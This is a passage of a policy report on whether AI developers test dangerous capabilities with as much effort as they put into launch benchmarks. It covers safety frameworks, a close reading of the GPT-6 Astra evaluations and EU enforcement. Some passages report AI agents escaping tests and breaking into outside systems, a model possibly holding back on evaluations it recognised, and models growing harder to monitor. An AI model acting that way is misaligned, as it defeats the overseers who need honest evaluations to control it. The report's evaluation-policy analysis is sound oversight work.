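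Under G42's policy, a weak test can make a model look safe. G42 presumes that its model is below the danger threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that is definitely below the threshold. Suppose the other company's model scored 60% with an elaborate scaffold and G42's scores 50% with a simple one. G42's model would pass, but a better scaffold added far more than 10 points in Pimpale and colleagues' software tests, so the gap might disappear or reverse if both models used the same scaffold. The comparison is fair only if G42 runs both models in the same strong set-up.

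### How Anthropic's promise disappeared

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, specified an amount of effort for testing. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the original testing method involved using 1% of compute for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer before the next danger threshold. None of the seven clauses in METR's comparison specifies an amount of effort.

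A year later, Anthropic replaced those figures with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential attackers. It explained that specific methods could become outdated as research advanced, and that the science of testing was not mature enough to justify a precise buffer. The objection to the buffer is strong, because a sixfold margin means little if nobody can predict what a model will do after that much scaling. The case against the 1% figure is weaker, because a fixed share of computing power can't guarantee good elicitation but would have been easy to check and could have served as a minimum alongside the attacker standard.

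In the policy history on its website, Anthropic (2026) also lists cases where it hadn't fully followed the letter of its first policy. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N (generating several answers and choosing the best one). Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and began to track such gaps. It also finished one round of tests three days late to give its teams time to improve their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

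Anthropic concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it should track its own compliance better. The missing best-of-N tests are also a reason to make rules specific, because a reviewer can easily see whether testers tried several answers but will find it much harder to judge whether they matched a realistic attacker.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has no elicitation clause. Its nearest equivalent is a promise to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example with capability evaluations. The policy does not require Anthropic to test models without safety training, do basic fine-tuning or match attackers' resources. In the launch-post example, Anthropic could argue that one attempt with 10 million tokens was part of a significant effort, and an outsider would have little basis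 in the policy to disagree.

The new policy replaces rules about methods with a published argument for safety. Anthropic must issue a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its models' capabilities, its evaluations, its safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Weak elicitation should make the argument for safety less convincing, and reviewers can point that out. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

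How well this works depends on who reviews the argument. Anthropic wants outside reviewers who understand how evaluations can mislead, and it will ask them to judge the strength of its analysis. They could ask why a model got fewer attempts in a dangerous-capability test than in the test behind a score published at launch. But the policy requires outside review only when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research to a very high degree, or when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. The trust also receives the Risk Reports and approves the choice of reviewers.

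Anthropic doesn't have to publish a Risk Report with each new model. But if it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analyzed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. Headline claims would be useful evidence of whether a model meets this condition, because it would be awkward for Anthropic to advertise a major advance while treating the model as only slightly more capable. The policy requires the analysis but doesn't set a minimum standard for the tests behind it.

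Good tests in one Risk Report also don't commit Anthropic to equally good tests in the next. The company promises to keep its practices in line with the safeguards a report describes, or to report noteworthy changes, but that promise doesn't cover test methods. Anthropic could describe ten attempts per task in one report and only one in the next without breaking the promise.

The 2026 policy is therefore weaker on elicitation than version 2.2. As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic must still meet Appendix 3.2. It also has a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's AI transparency law (SB 53) and other legal requirements. In its announcement of that framework, Anthropic describes a system of tiers for evaluating capabilities but gives no elicitation standard. It is odd that the EU's rules now have a more detailed elicitation standard than the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Anthropic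 presents as its view of what best practice should be.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI also keeps its safety policy separate from its legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its duties under the Code and the California law. The framework repeats that one-time elicitation gives only a lower bound on capability, but it leaves out any mention of the highest settings, the best scaffolds and the model version that almost never refuses.

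OpenAI refers to "state-of-the-art evaluations", which is less precise than the Code's requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation. A hacking test could have excellent tasks, written and checked by experts, and still give the model too few tokens to finish them. OpenAI must meet the Code's standard whatever its summary omits, and it says the two frameworks together describe its practices. But the detailed wording is in the *Preparedness Framework*, while OpenAI designated the governance framework for California's law. That could matter to anyone trying to enforce the promise.

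The governance framework includes a safety margin. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that it had, because it couldn't rule this out. This can make up for weak elicitation, but only if testers recognize how uncertain their result is and don't mistake a low score for strong evidence of safety.

OpenAI is still developing its approach to manipulation, one of the four risks in the Code. It believes monitoring after release may deal with many manipulation risks better than model evaluations before release. If the company runs no evaluation before release, there is no test for a parity rule to strengthen, however much effort went into the launch scores.

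OpenAI's more detailed wording may soon change. In August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* as its models approached or crossed the danger thresholds. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* lists stronger monitoring, earlier alignment and security safeguards, and more computing power for understanding how the company's models reason and act, but no changes to elicitation. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company that can spare that much computing power would find it hard to argue that it lacks enough for a few thousand longer danger tests.

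In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity and still linked to the company's announcement of the 2025 version. It matters whether the rewritten framework keeps the references to the highest settings, the best scaffolds and negligible refusals, because replacing them with "state-of-the-art evaluations" would turn a fairly specific aim into a general one.

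### How outside assessors scored the policies

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI risk management, scored the same twelve companies before Anthropic's rewrite. It scored each company on each of 65 weighted criteria, based partly on practices in aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for the scores. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyze and reduce risks, and how they oversee the whole process. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

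One policy scored 75% for matching its elicitation to likely attackers, more than double the best overall score, so at least one company had developed this promise much further than the rest of its policy. The scores are based on written commitments, which the assessors caution may not reflect actual practice. A company that tests its models carefully but has a vague policy would score badly.

The assessors also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had already written down for each criterion. The result was 54%, three times the median. They use this figure to argue that companies could improve a lot without inventing any practices.

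The same exercise for elicitation would produce a much stronger clause than any company has published. It would combine the word "will" from G42, the highest settings and best scaffolds from OpenAI, the minimum of basic fine-tuning from Anthropic's version 2.2, and attackers' resources from Microsoft. Anthropic has since dropped its part, so not every company thinks such detail belongs in a policy. But each part has appeared in a real policy, which makes the whole harder to dismiss as unrealistic.

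In the launch-post example, the combined clause would require the safety team to test with 50 million tokens and ten attempts, because the model supports that much and an attacker could afford it. The team still wouldn't have to run its set-up on the advertised software benchmark, so a poor scaffold could go unnoticed.

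## How to check a release

An outside reader can check a release against the draft parity rule by comparing two public documents. The launch post gives the headline claims, often with some of their settings in footnotes. The system card describes the dangerous-capability evaluations. The check has six steps:

1. List the headline claims and the settings behind each one.
2. List the dangerous-capability evaluations and their settings, and mark those where the model came out below a danger threshold.
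3. Pair each marked test with the headline claim closest to it in subject and kind of work.
4. Compare the two set-ups on model version, reasoning effort, token budget, attempts, scaffold and tools.
5. Note any setting the developer hasn't disclosed, and judge the danger test as matched, weaker, stronger or impossible to tell.
6. If the danger test is weaker or the reader can't tell, ask the developer for a reason or a rerun.

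A reader can call a danger test weaker if even one setting is weaker and that setting probably affects the score. To call the test matched, the reader has to know every setting that matters. "Impossible to tell" will therefore be a common verdict. It doesn't mean that the developer broke the rule, because the developer may have run a strong test and described it badly.

This check compares settings rather than results. Running the safety team's set-up on an advertised benchmark would be more informative, but usually only the developer can do that.

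### Listing the claims and the tests

GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because its danger test results differed by area. OpenAI rated it Critical, the top level, for cybersecurity, but below Critical for biology and below High for AI self-improvement, which covers the ability to speed up AI research. Test settings matter most in biology and self-improvement, where a stronger test might have changed the conclusion.

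The tables in the launch post give 34 capability scores for Astra. According to a general note, each is the best result at any effort level, and OpenAI ran the tests in its research environment or through its API, the interface that software developers use. Footnotes give more detail for only a few scores. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, Astra received extra instructions to follow each project's conventions and avoid unnecessary test files. OpenAI says it didn't optimize this prompt for the benchmark. For most of the other scores, the notes don't specify which effort level produced the result, how many tokens the model used or what scaffold it had.

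The table compares some of Astra's headline claims and danger tests. "Not stated" means the written descriptions don't give the setting. The charts are also worth checking, since a token count may appear only on an axis.

| Test | Model version | Reasoning effort | Token or time budget | Attempts | Scaffold and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym (headline claim and danger test) | Without production safeguards | Best of any level | Token cap of unstated size; no time limit | Not stated | Offline; no installing software |
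| Attack on a real browser (danger test) | Without production safeguards | "Ultra" | Ran for 41 hours in total | Not stated | OpenAI's Codex agent software; web access; up to 64 subagents |
| Terminal-Bench Science (headline claim) | Astra | Best of any level | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Virus packaging (danger test) | Not stated whether helpful-only | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Python; web search; no GPU |
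| FrontierCode (headline claim) | Astra | Best of any level | Not stated | Not stated | Extra coding instructions |
| Research debugging (danger test) | Astra | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| PostTrainBench Lite (danger test) | Astra | Not stated | 5 hours | Not stated | One GPU; internet access |

The reader should record the date of the comparison, because developers correct their documents after publishing them. For example, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores on September 22, 19 days after publishing the system card, because it had misconfigured the original runs.

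### Hacking tests

Astra's hacking danger tests used at least as much effort as the tests behind its launch claims. The system card, which assesses the model's danger, includes all five hacking benchmarks from the launch table. On ExploitGym, where a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack, OpenAI set no time limit for either document's results. On ExploitBench, a similar test, the danger score counts the best results from five attempts at each flaw.

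The attack on a real browser was stronger than any used to produce a launch score. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but experts found that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual protections. Astra then needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. The experts could supervise the model for safety, but OpenAI didn't let them offer ideas or steer the research.

Two settings were still restrictive. ExploitGym ran offline and didn't let the model install software. OpenAI says this helps prevent cheating and escapes from the test environment, which is a good reason for the restriction. The test with recent browser flaws had a 300-turn limit, the same limit that held back GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither restriction could have changed the outcome, because Astra had already reached the top level.

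Inflated scores are a greater concern when a model is above a threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thinks earlier exposure to the flaws may have helped. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. It scored 39.0% on flaws disclosed after its knowledge cutoff.

### Biology tests

Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional threshold on all four tests for Critical biology. The test descriptions don't give enough settings to compare the tests with the launch claims. OpenAI says it tried various elicitation methods, with scaffolding and prompting "where relevant", but it doesn't say which methods it used on each test.

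Astra came closest to the threshold on the virus-packaging test, which uses AAV, a virus used in gene therapy. The model gets 5,000 examples of altered virus shells, with measurements of how well each one packages, and has to predict the results for 1,100 more. A perfect ranking scores 1, and the threshold was 0.600. Astra scored 0.528 and a simple protein model scored 0.288. Astra was much further from the threshold when predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, where its best score was 0.45 and the threshold was 0.75. A reader with time to ask about only one biology test should therefore choose virus packaging.

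Astra had Python and web search for that test, but its computer had no GPU, the type of chip that AI developers use to train models. An expert trying to design a virus would probably have access to one. The missing GPU may have made little difference, because OpenAI also supplied embeddings, which are a protein model's numerical summaries of the sequences. Rerunning the test with a GPU would show how much it matters.

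Comparing trends in advertised scores and safety-test scores can also reveal a problem. Among the headline benchmarks, Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work at a command line, is probably the most similar to the virus-packaging test. The Terminal-Bench Science score rose from 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 64.6% for Astra, while the virus-packaging score stayed flat, at 0.529 for Sol and 0.528 for Astra. The safety team could have missed an improvement, or Astra may have improved more at using computers than at biology. The advertised biology scores are consistent with the second explanation, since they rose much less, from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench and from 32.3% to 37.1% on GeneBench Pro.

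Tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, fit that explanation. Astra did no better than Sol on a test of knowledge about human pathogens. But when rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol.

#### Checking the helpful-only version

A helpful-only version can weaken a test if the training that removes refusals also damages the model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* defines a model without safeguards as one that never refuses and is at least roughly as capable as the ordinary version on uncontroversial tasks. A reader can check whether capability was preserved when a developer reports both versions' scores on a harmless task.

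The helpful-only version of Astra did worse at predicting mutations in a human protein, a task that is harmless in itself, but slightly better on the coronavirus test and at predicting how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve. Chance could explain such small differences, and they aren't evidence that the helpful-only version is broadly weaker. For virus packaging, OpenAI gives only one Astra score and doesn't say which version it's for.

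#### Reconciling two scores for the same test

Refusals can make two testers' scores look further apart than they are. SecureBio wrote a set of 322 virology questions that OpenAI also uses. OpenAI reports 55.78% for Astra, or 63.11% if it counts refusals as correct. The difference means that Astra refused about 7.33% of the questions. SecureBio leaves refused questions out altogether, so the comparable OpenAI figure is

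55.78 ÷ (100 − 7.33) ≈ 60.2%

SecureBio scored 57.8% in its own run on a pre-release version. With about 300 answered questions, the standard error of one score is nearly 3 points, so the 2.4-point gap from the developer's score could easily be chance. A reader should account for sampling error in this way before following NAAIMES's advice to investigate large gaps from a developer's scores.

A very low score is also worth investigating. In a test that OpenAI is now retiring, the model saw five candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target. Picking one at random would be right 20% of the time, but both versions of Astra scored 0.0%. OpenAI hadn't told the model how many would bind, so Astra may have named several or none. A score so far below chance suggests a problem with the answers or the scoring, and is poor evidence that the model lacks knowledge.

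### AI self-improvement tests

The clearest signs of weaker testing are in AI self-improvement. PostTrainBench Lite tests how well a model can improve a small AI model through further training on one GPU. Scores run from 0 for no improvement to 1 for matching the version already trained to follow instructions. The full benchmark allows ten hours, but OpenAI cut this to five. For its headline claim on ExploitGym, OpenAI removed the time limit to measure the model's full abilities. By that standard, the shorter limit makes PostTrainBench Lite a weaker test.

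The test covers 12 combinations of model and task, so restoring the full ten hours would add only 60 GPU-hours to each complete run, which makes cost an unconvincing reason for the five-hour limit. A better reason could be that Astra usually finished early or already scored close to 1, so extra time wouldn't help. OpenAI could settle this by reporting how many runs used all five hours.

For MLE-Bench Revised, a set of 72 machine-learning problems, OpenAI first used a special scaffold that spends extra test-time compute to produce a set of strong solutions. It then ranked the solutions that models produced without the scaffold against that set. This is a reasonable way to build a scale, but it means that OpenAI left a stronger set-up out of the danger score. No headline claim in the launch post cites this scaffold, so the pairing rule alone wouldn't catch the gap. The final term of the draft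 rule would, because it requires developers to use any easy way they know to raise the score.

The research debugging test is impossible to judge because OpenAI's description gives no effort level, token budget or scaffold. The model has to find 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78.05%, below the threshold for High.

Arithmetic can recover some of the missing information. Solving 32 of 41 bugs gives 78.05%. If OpenAI had averaged several attempts per bug, the score would usually not correspond to a whole number of bugs, so OpenAI probably recorded one result for each bug, either from a single attempt or from the best of several. Astra's 41.36% on a 108-question biology test would be 44.67 correct answers, so a single attempt per question can't explain it. But it matches 134 correct answers out of 324, which could come from averaging three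 attempts per question. This method can mislead if testers give partial credit or drop some questions.

OpenAI should also say whether Astra could use Codex's new memory feature in the debugging test. The launch post promotes the feature as a way for Astra to keep notes during long jobs and search its earlier work. This could affect the score, because OpenAI notes that many of the debugging tasks involve searching through large amounts of information, and each extra bug solved would add 2.4 points. But neither document shows that the feature would have taken Astra over the threshold.

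### Checking the November release

The launch claims for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, show why readers need to check how a developer counted attempts. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet benchmark correctly in all five attempts. Extra attempts lower this score, whereas they raise a pass@5 score, which requires only one success in five. A model with a 91% chance of success on every attempt would score about 62% on this measure, because 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62. A danger test that allowed only one attempt would therefore not put the model at a disadvantage compared with this benchmark, as it would compared with a pass@5 benchmark.

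The launch also included Astra for Law, a specially configured version that scored higher than the ordinary model on a legal benchmark. The reader should list this score as a separate claim, because the rule ties each score to a version. The legal score probably has little bearing on hacking or biology.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) makes step 2 easier because it has separate sections for the evaluations that OpenAI used to assess each threshold and for "additional informational assessments". A reader can start with the first group without guessing which tests affected the decision.

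The reader should look most closely at Sol's self-improvement tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's conclusion that Astra reaches High for self-improvement and Sol doesn't. But IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI also advertised that Sol came within 0.5 percentage points of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, with both models at maximum reasoning settings. The two models could be almost equal at writing code and still differ at research. To rule out a difference in testing, the reader should check whether Sol also ran at its maximum setting in the self-improvement tests, and whether it had the same scaffold and time as Astra.

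On OpenAI's biology tests for the High level, the new Astra scored slightly lower than the September model. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found both gains and losses. thezvi thinks the best explanation is that the new Astra recognized OpenAI's tests and held back, but differences in the tasks or in elicitation could also explain the disagreement. Before drawing a conclusion, a reader would want to compare Sequitur's settings with OpenAI's, and OpenAI could run its own tests with Sequitur's set-up.

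### Earlier checks

In 2025, Stein-Perlman did a less formal check of reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Too little information was public for a systematic comparison, so the review used selected examples. These show that the problem occurred in some cases, but not how common it was.

The most striking example comes from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. On part of the benchmark, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, known informally as Sonnet 3.6, and 0.24 from the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by 0.30, ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain why.

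The number of attempts allowed per task can change a score substantially. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. When it recalculated the result to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72.

Much of the review instead criticized companies for publishing high scores and calling their models safe without stating what score would have changed their minds. OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises without internet access, and OpenAI still judged it not dangerous. Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, and Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten two of them.

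Reporting of thresholds has improved, at least for OpenAI's biology tests. The company now publishes a threshold for each test and some of its reasoning. For three of the four tests for Critical biology, OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts, though it admitted that the right threshold was hard to choose. Readers can see how close Astra came to each threshold, even without knowing all the settings.

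In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' published elicitation methods with Appendix 3.2 of the Code. It found methods for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but listed Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as "Not Mentioned". Those five may still have done elicitation, and a developer can report its methods to the AI Office without publishing them. But an outside reader couldn't get past step 2 for any of the five developers' models.

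The three developers that reported methods gave different amounts of detail. Anthropic described prompts it improved after studying failed answers, and a hacking scaffold that automatically summarized earlier work. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in its hacking tests. In its machine-learning research tests, it gave the model either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, so a reader can work out that the model had about 32 hours in total either way.

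The Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI didn't specify which GPT-5 tests had used its custom training, scaffolds and prompts. Ten months later, OpenAI made a general statement about Astra's elicitation that left much the same gap.

### What developers need to disclose

The check works only if the developer publishes the six settings in the table for every headline claim and every danger test it relies on. Readers also need the scoring method, the refusal rate, the danger threshold and the share of runs that hit a limit. OpenAI's footnote about Sol's 300-turn limit is a good example because it gives the capped score, a score with fewer interruptions and the reason for the difference.

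Most testers should already have this information. NAAIMES tells outside evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, the prompts, and the model and scoring settings. They should also keep complete logs, record which settings they tried and discarded, and label each run by purpose so that nobody confuses a trial run with the final test. If a developer's launch and safety teams kept such records, step 4 would mostly mean comparing two settings files.

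Two providers can run the same model with different memory limits or numerical precision, so a lower score on another provider's copy doesn't necessarily mean the developer's claim is wrong.

NAAIMES builds on NIST AI 800-2, guidance from the US standards agency, which calls elicitation "performance optimisation". NAAIMES does not cover how to design scaffolds and secure environments for agent tests, and refers readers to NIST and other sources for that advice. It also recommends preregistration, in which testers write down and approve their plan before they start work with the model. A preregistered plan would let a reader see whether a developer chose a five-hour limit before or after seeing the results.

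A reader can't tell what a score means from the settings alone. For chemical and biological tests, a report that follows the STREAM standard provides the missing information and shows which tests to mark in step 2.

Developers should also publish results for the model with and without safeguards, and describe both versions clearly. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* reviewed company practice and found that Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards. Meta described some hacking tests as running "without guardrails", but the model still refused some requests. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused. OpenAI did better, publishing detailed results for both versions of its o1 model.

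A score measured only with safeguards on doesn't show whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or the safeguards are suppressing it. Suppose a model scores 20% on a biology test with its safeguards on. If it scores 22% without them, it probably lacks the ability being tested, provided the elicitation was good. If it scores 80% without them, the safeguards are suppressing a dangerous ability that someone might recover with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around refusals) or by stealing the model.

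The same paper proposes that when details are too dangerous to publish, developers inform government bodies and tell the public at least whether the model crossed each threshold. But publishing most of the settings needed for a parity check, such as the effort level, token budget and number of attempts, wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. A company that keeps its scaffold secret can still state whether its launch and safety teams used the same one.

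## Who can enforce it

No law contains a parity rule, so nobody can punish a developer for breaking one. But some authorities can enforce related duties, such as the Code's elicitation standard or a promise in a company's own policy. Their power over a weak danger test depends on whether they can see its settings and whether they can order a better one.

In the launch-post example, the company advertises a software score from ten attempts per task with up to 50 million tokens each, while its hacking test allows one attempt and 10 million tokens.

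### What the AI Office can see

Under the Code, a developer must send the AI Office a Model Report on each new model. The report has to explain how the developer ran and scored its danger tests, how it elicited the model, and how the scores compare across model versions and settings. In the example, the single attempt and the 10-million-token cap should therefore appear in the report, but the developer doesn't have to list the launch team's settings beside them.

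The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples could show whether the model ran out of tokens. If 40% of runs hit the token limit, the chance that at least one of five samples would show it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. If 10% did, the chance is about 41%.

The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the EU market, with only the redactions that national security laws require. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first. The interim report has to give the reasons for releasing the model but doesn't have to describe the elicitation, so the AI Office may not learn how the developer ran its tests until three weeks after launch.

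Measure 10.1 lists further records that the developer must keep for at least ten years after release and provide on request. They include detailed descriptions of its model evaluations and of how the model fits into larger AI systems. If the developer sells its launch scaffold as part of a product, the description of those systems should cover the scaffold.

The developer must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment. If it relies on a best-practice or state-of-the-art method to comply with the Code, it must be able to justify that choice. In the example, the AI Office could ask why the safety team thought one attempt was enough. But Measure 10.1 doesn't specify when the developer must write down its reasons, and the developer may wait for a request before compiling the material. The AI Office might therefore have trouble telling a reason recorded before the test from one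 invented afterward.

The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2, developers publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. A summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information. If a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report. A developer could therefore give the AI Office all its test settings without publishing any of them.

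The AI Office can ask for the missing launch settings. According to Mondaq, it can require any additional information it needs to check compliance with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The settings behind a headline claim probably qualify, because they help show what the model can do when the developer tries hard. If the company kept good records, it could answer most of the question by sending the settings files for both tests.

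### What the AI Office can order

If the company's information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission require the company to give it access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, along with every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so a company can't hold back a long test by slowing the model down. It can also make the company switch off logging, which keeps the company from seeing what the testers try.

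With this access, the AI Office could run the hacking test at the launch team's settings and see whether the score rises. The Office would probably also want the launch scaffold. The regulation doesn't mention scaffolds, so a company might argue that the software around a model isn't part of the model. That argument looks weak, because the company must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

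The AI Office can also require corrective measures. In the example, the obvious measure would be to rerun the hacking test with ten attempts and 50 million tokens. In serious cases, the AI Office can restrict the model's availability in the EU. The Commission can keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings, but only if there is an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. A weak hacking test probably wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't show whether the model is dangerous.

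Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

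The Commission can fine a company for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules, and also for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. The last two may be easier to prove. To show that one attempt was too few, the AI Office would have to argue about the state of the art in elicitation. But if the company had told the AI Office that its test allowed ten attempts, the Office could prove this false from the logs alone.

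In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that corrective orders will outnumber large fines in the first year. Weijdema thinks an order to stop using a system until the company proves compliance could hurt more than a fine.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties.

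In some of those questions, the Commission asked what access companies give external evaluators and how they follow up on the evaluators' safety recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. This is the closest the AI Office is known to have come to asking whether companies put as much effort into dangerous-capability tests as into the tests behind their capability claims. A company's answer might show, for example, that it never ran a longer hacking test that an evaluator had recommended.

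The Commission then addressed the summer's security incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during testing. At a press briefing on September 11, a spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

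The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each for information about the incidents and had their replies by November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

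The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies. It has not fined either company. These cases are about agents that escaped from tests, but they could bear on elicitation if the Commission examines whether the companies underestimated their models' hacking abilities.

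The companies may challenge the Commission's authority over testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules in the test phase, but would apply them once a model got out and affected the EU market. This shouldn't protect a company that runs a weak danger test on a model it later sells in the EU, because it relied on that test to justify the release. But it could make the rules much harder to enforce when the weak test is on an unreleased model.

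Staffing may be a bigger obstacle. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. They have to cover every developer of the most advanced models and all four systemic risks. Uuk summarizes a November letter in which several civil society groups and researchers told EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and other claims.

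### Who can alert the AI Office

With so few staff, the AI Office will depend partly on tips. Its public complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers, according to Help Net Security. A reader who found a gap between a launch post and a system card couldn't report it through the tool.

People with inside knowledge can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool and answer follow-up questions through its secure inbox. An engineer who knew that the launch team had a much better scaffold than the safety team could report this and tell the AI Office which files to request.

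Third, companies that build products on someone else's model can file a formal complaint if they suspect the model's developer has broken its duties. For example, a company might discover that the model finds far more software flaws in the company's product than the developer's system card suggests. But the company depends on the developer for access to the model, so it may be reluctant to complain.

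### Developers that haven't signed the Code

The AI Office has the same powers over a developer that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta. It can demand information, test the developer's models and impose fines.

The AI Office would apply a different standard to Meta. Meta never agreed to Appendix 3.2, so the Office could not accuse it of a breach and would have to rely on Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk using standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Code's elicitation standard would still be useful evidence of what "state of the art" means. Meta would need to show that its own method was adequate, and in the example it would have to defend the single attempt without pointing to any agreed text.

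Signing the Code doesn't guarantee protection either, since the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. Article 101(1) of the Act requires the Commission to take into account a company's commitments under a code of practice when setting a fine. This might reduce the fine for a signatory that had largely kept its commitments, but the article doesn't guarantee a reduction, and the Commission could also impose a higher fine for a broken commitment.

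Developers have more time to bring older models into compliance. For models released before August 2, 2025, the deadline is August 2, 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### When a company breaks its own promise

A safety framework begins as a voluntary document, but a law or code can make its promises enforceable. The Code requires signatories to implement the processes described in the framework they submit to the AI Office. They must also review the framework at least every 12 months and record any cases where they didn't follow it, with the reasons. If a company promised ten attempts in hacking tests but its safety team allowed only one, the company should record that in the review.

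California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by penalizing developers that break their own commitments. Its strictest duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Violating the framework carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the state attorney general can sue for it.

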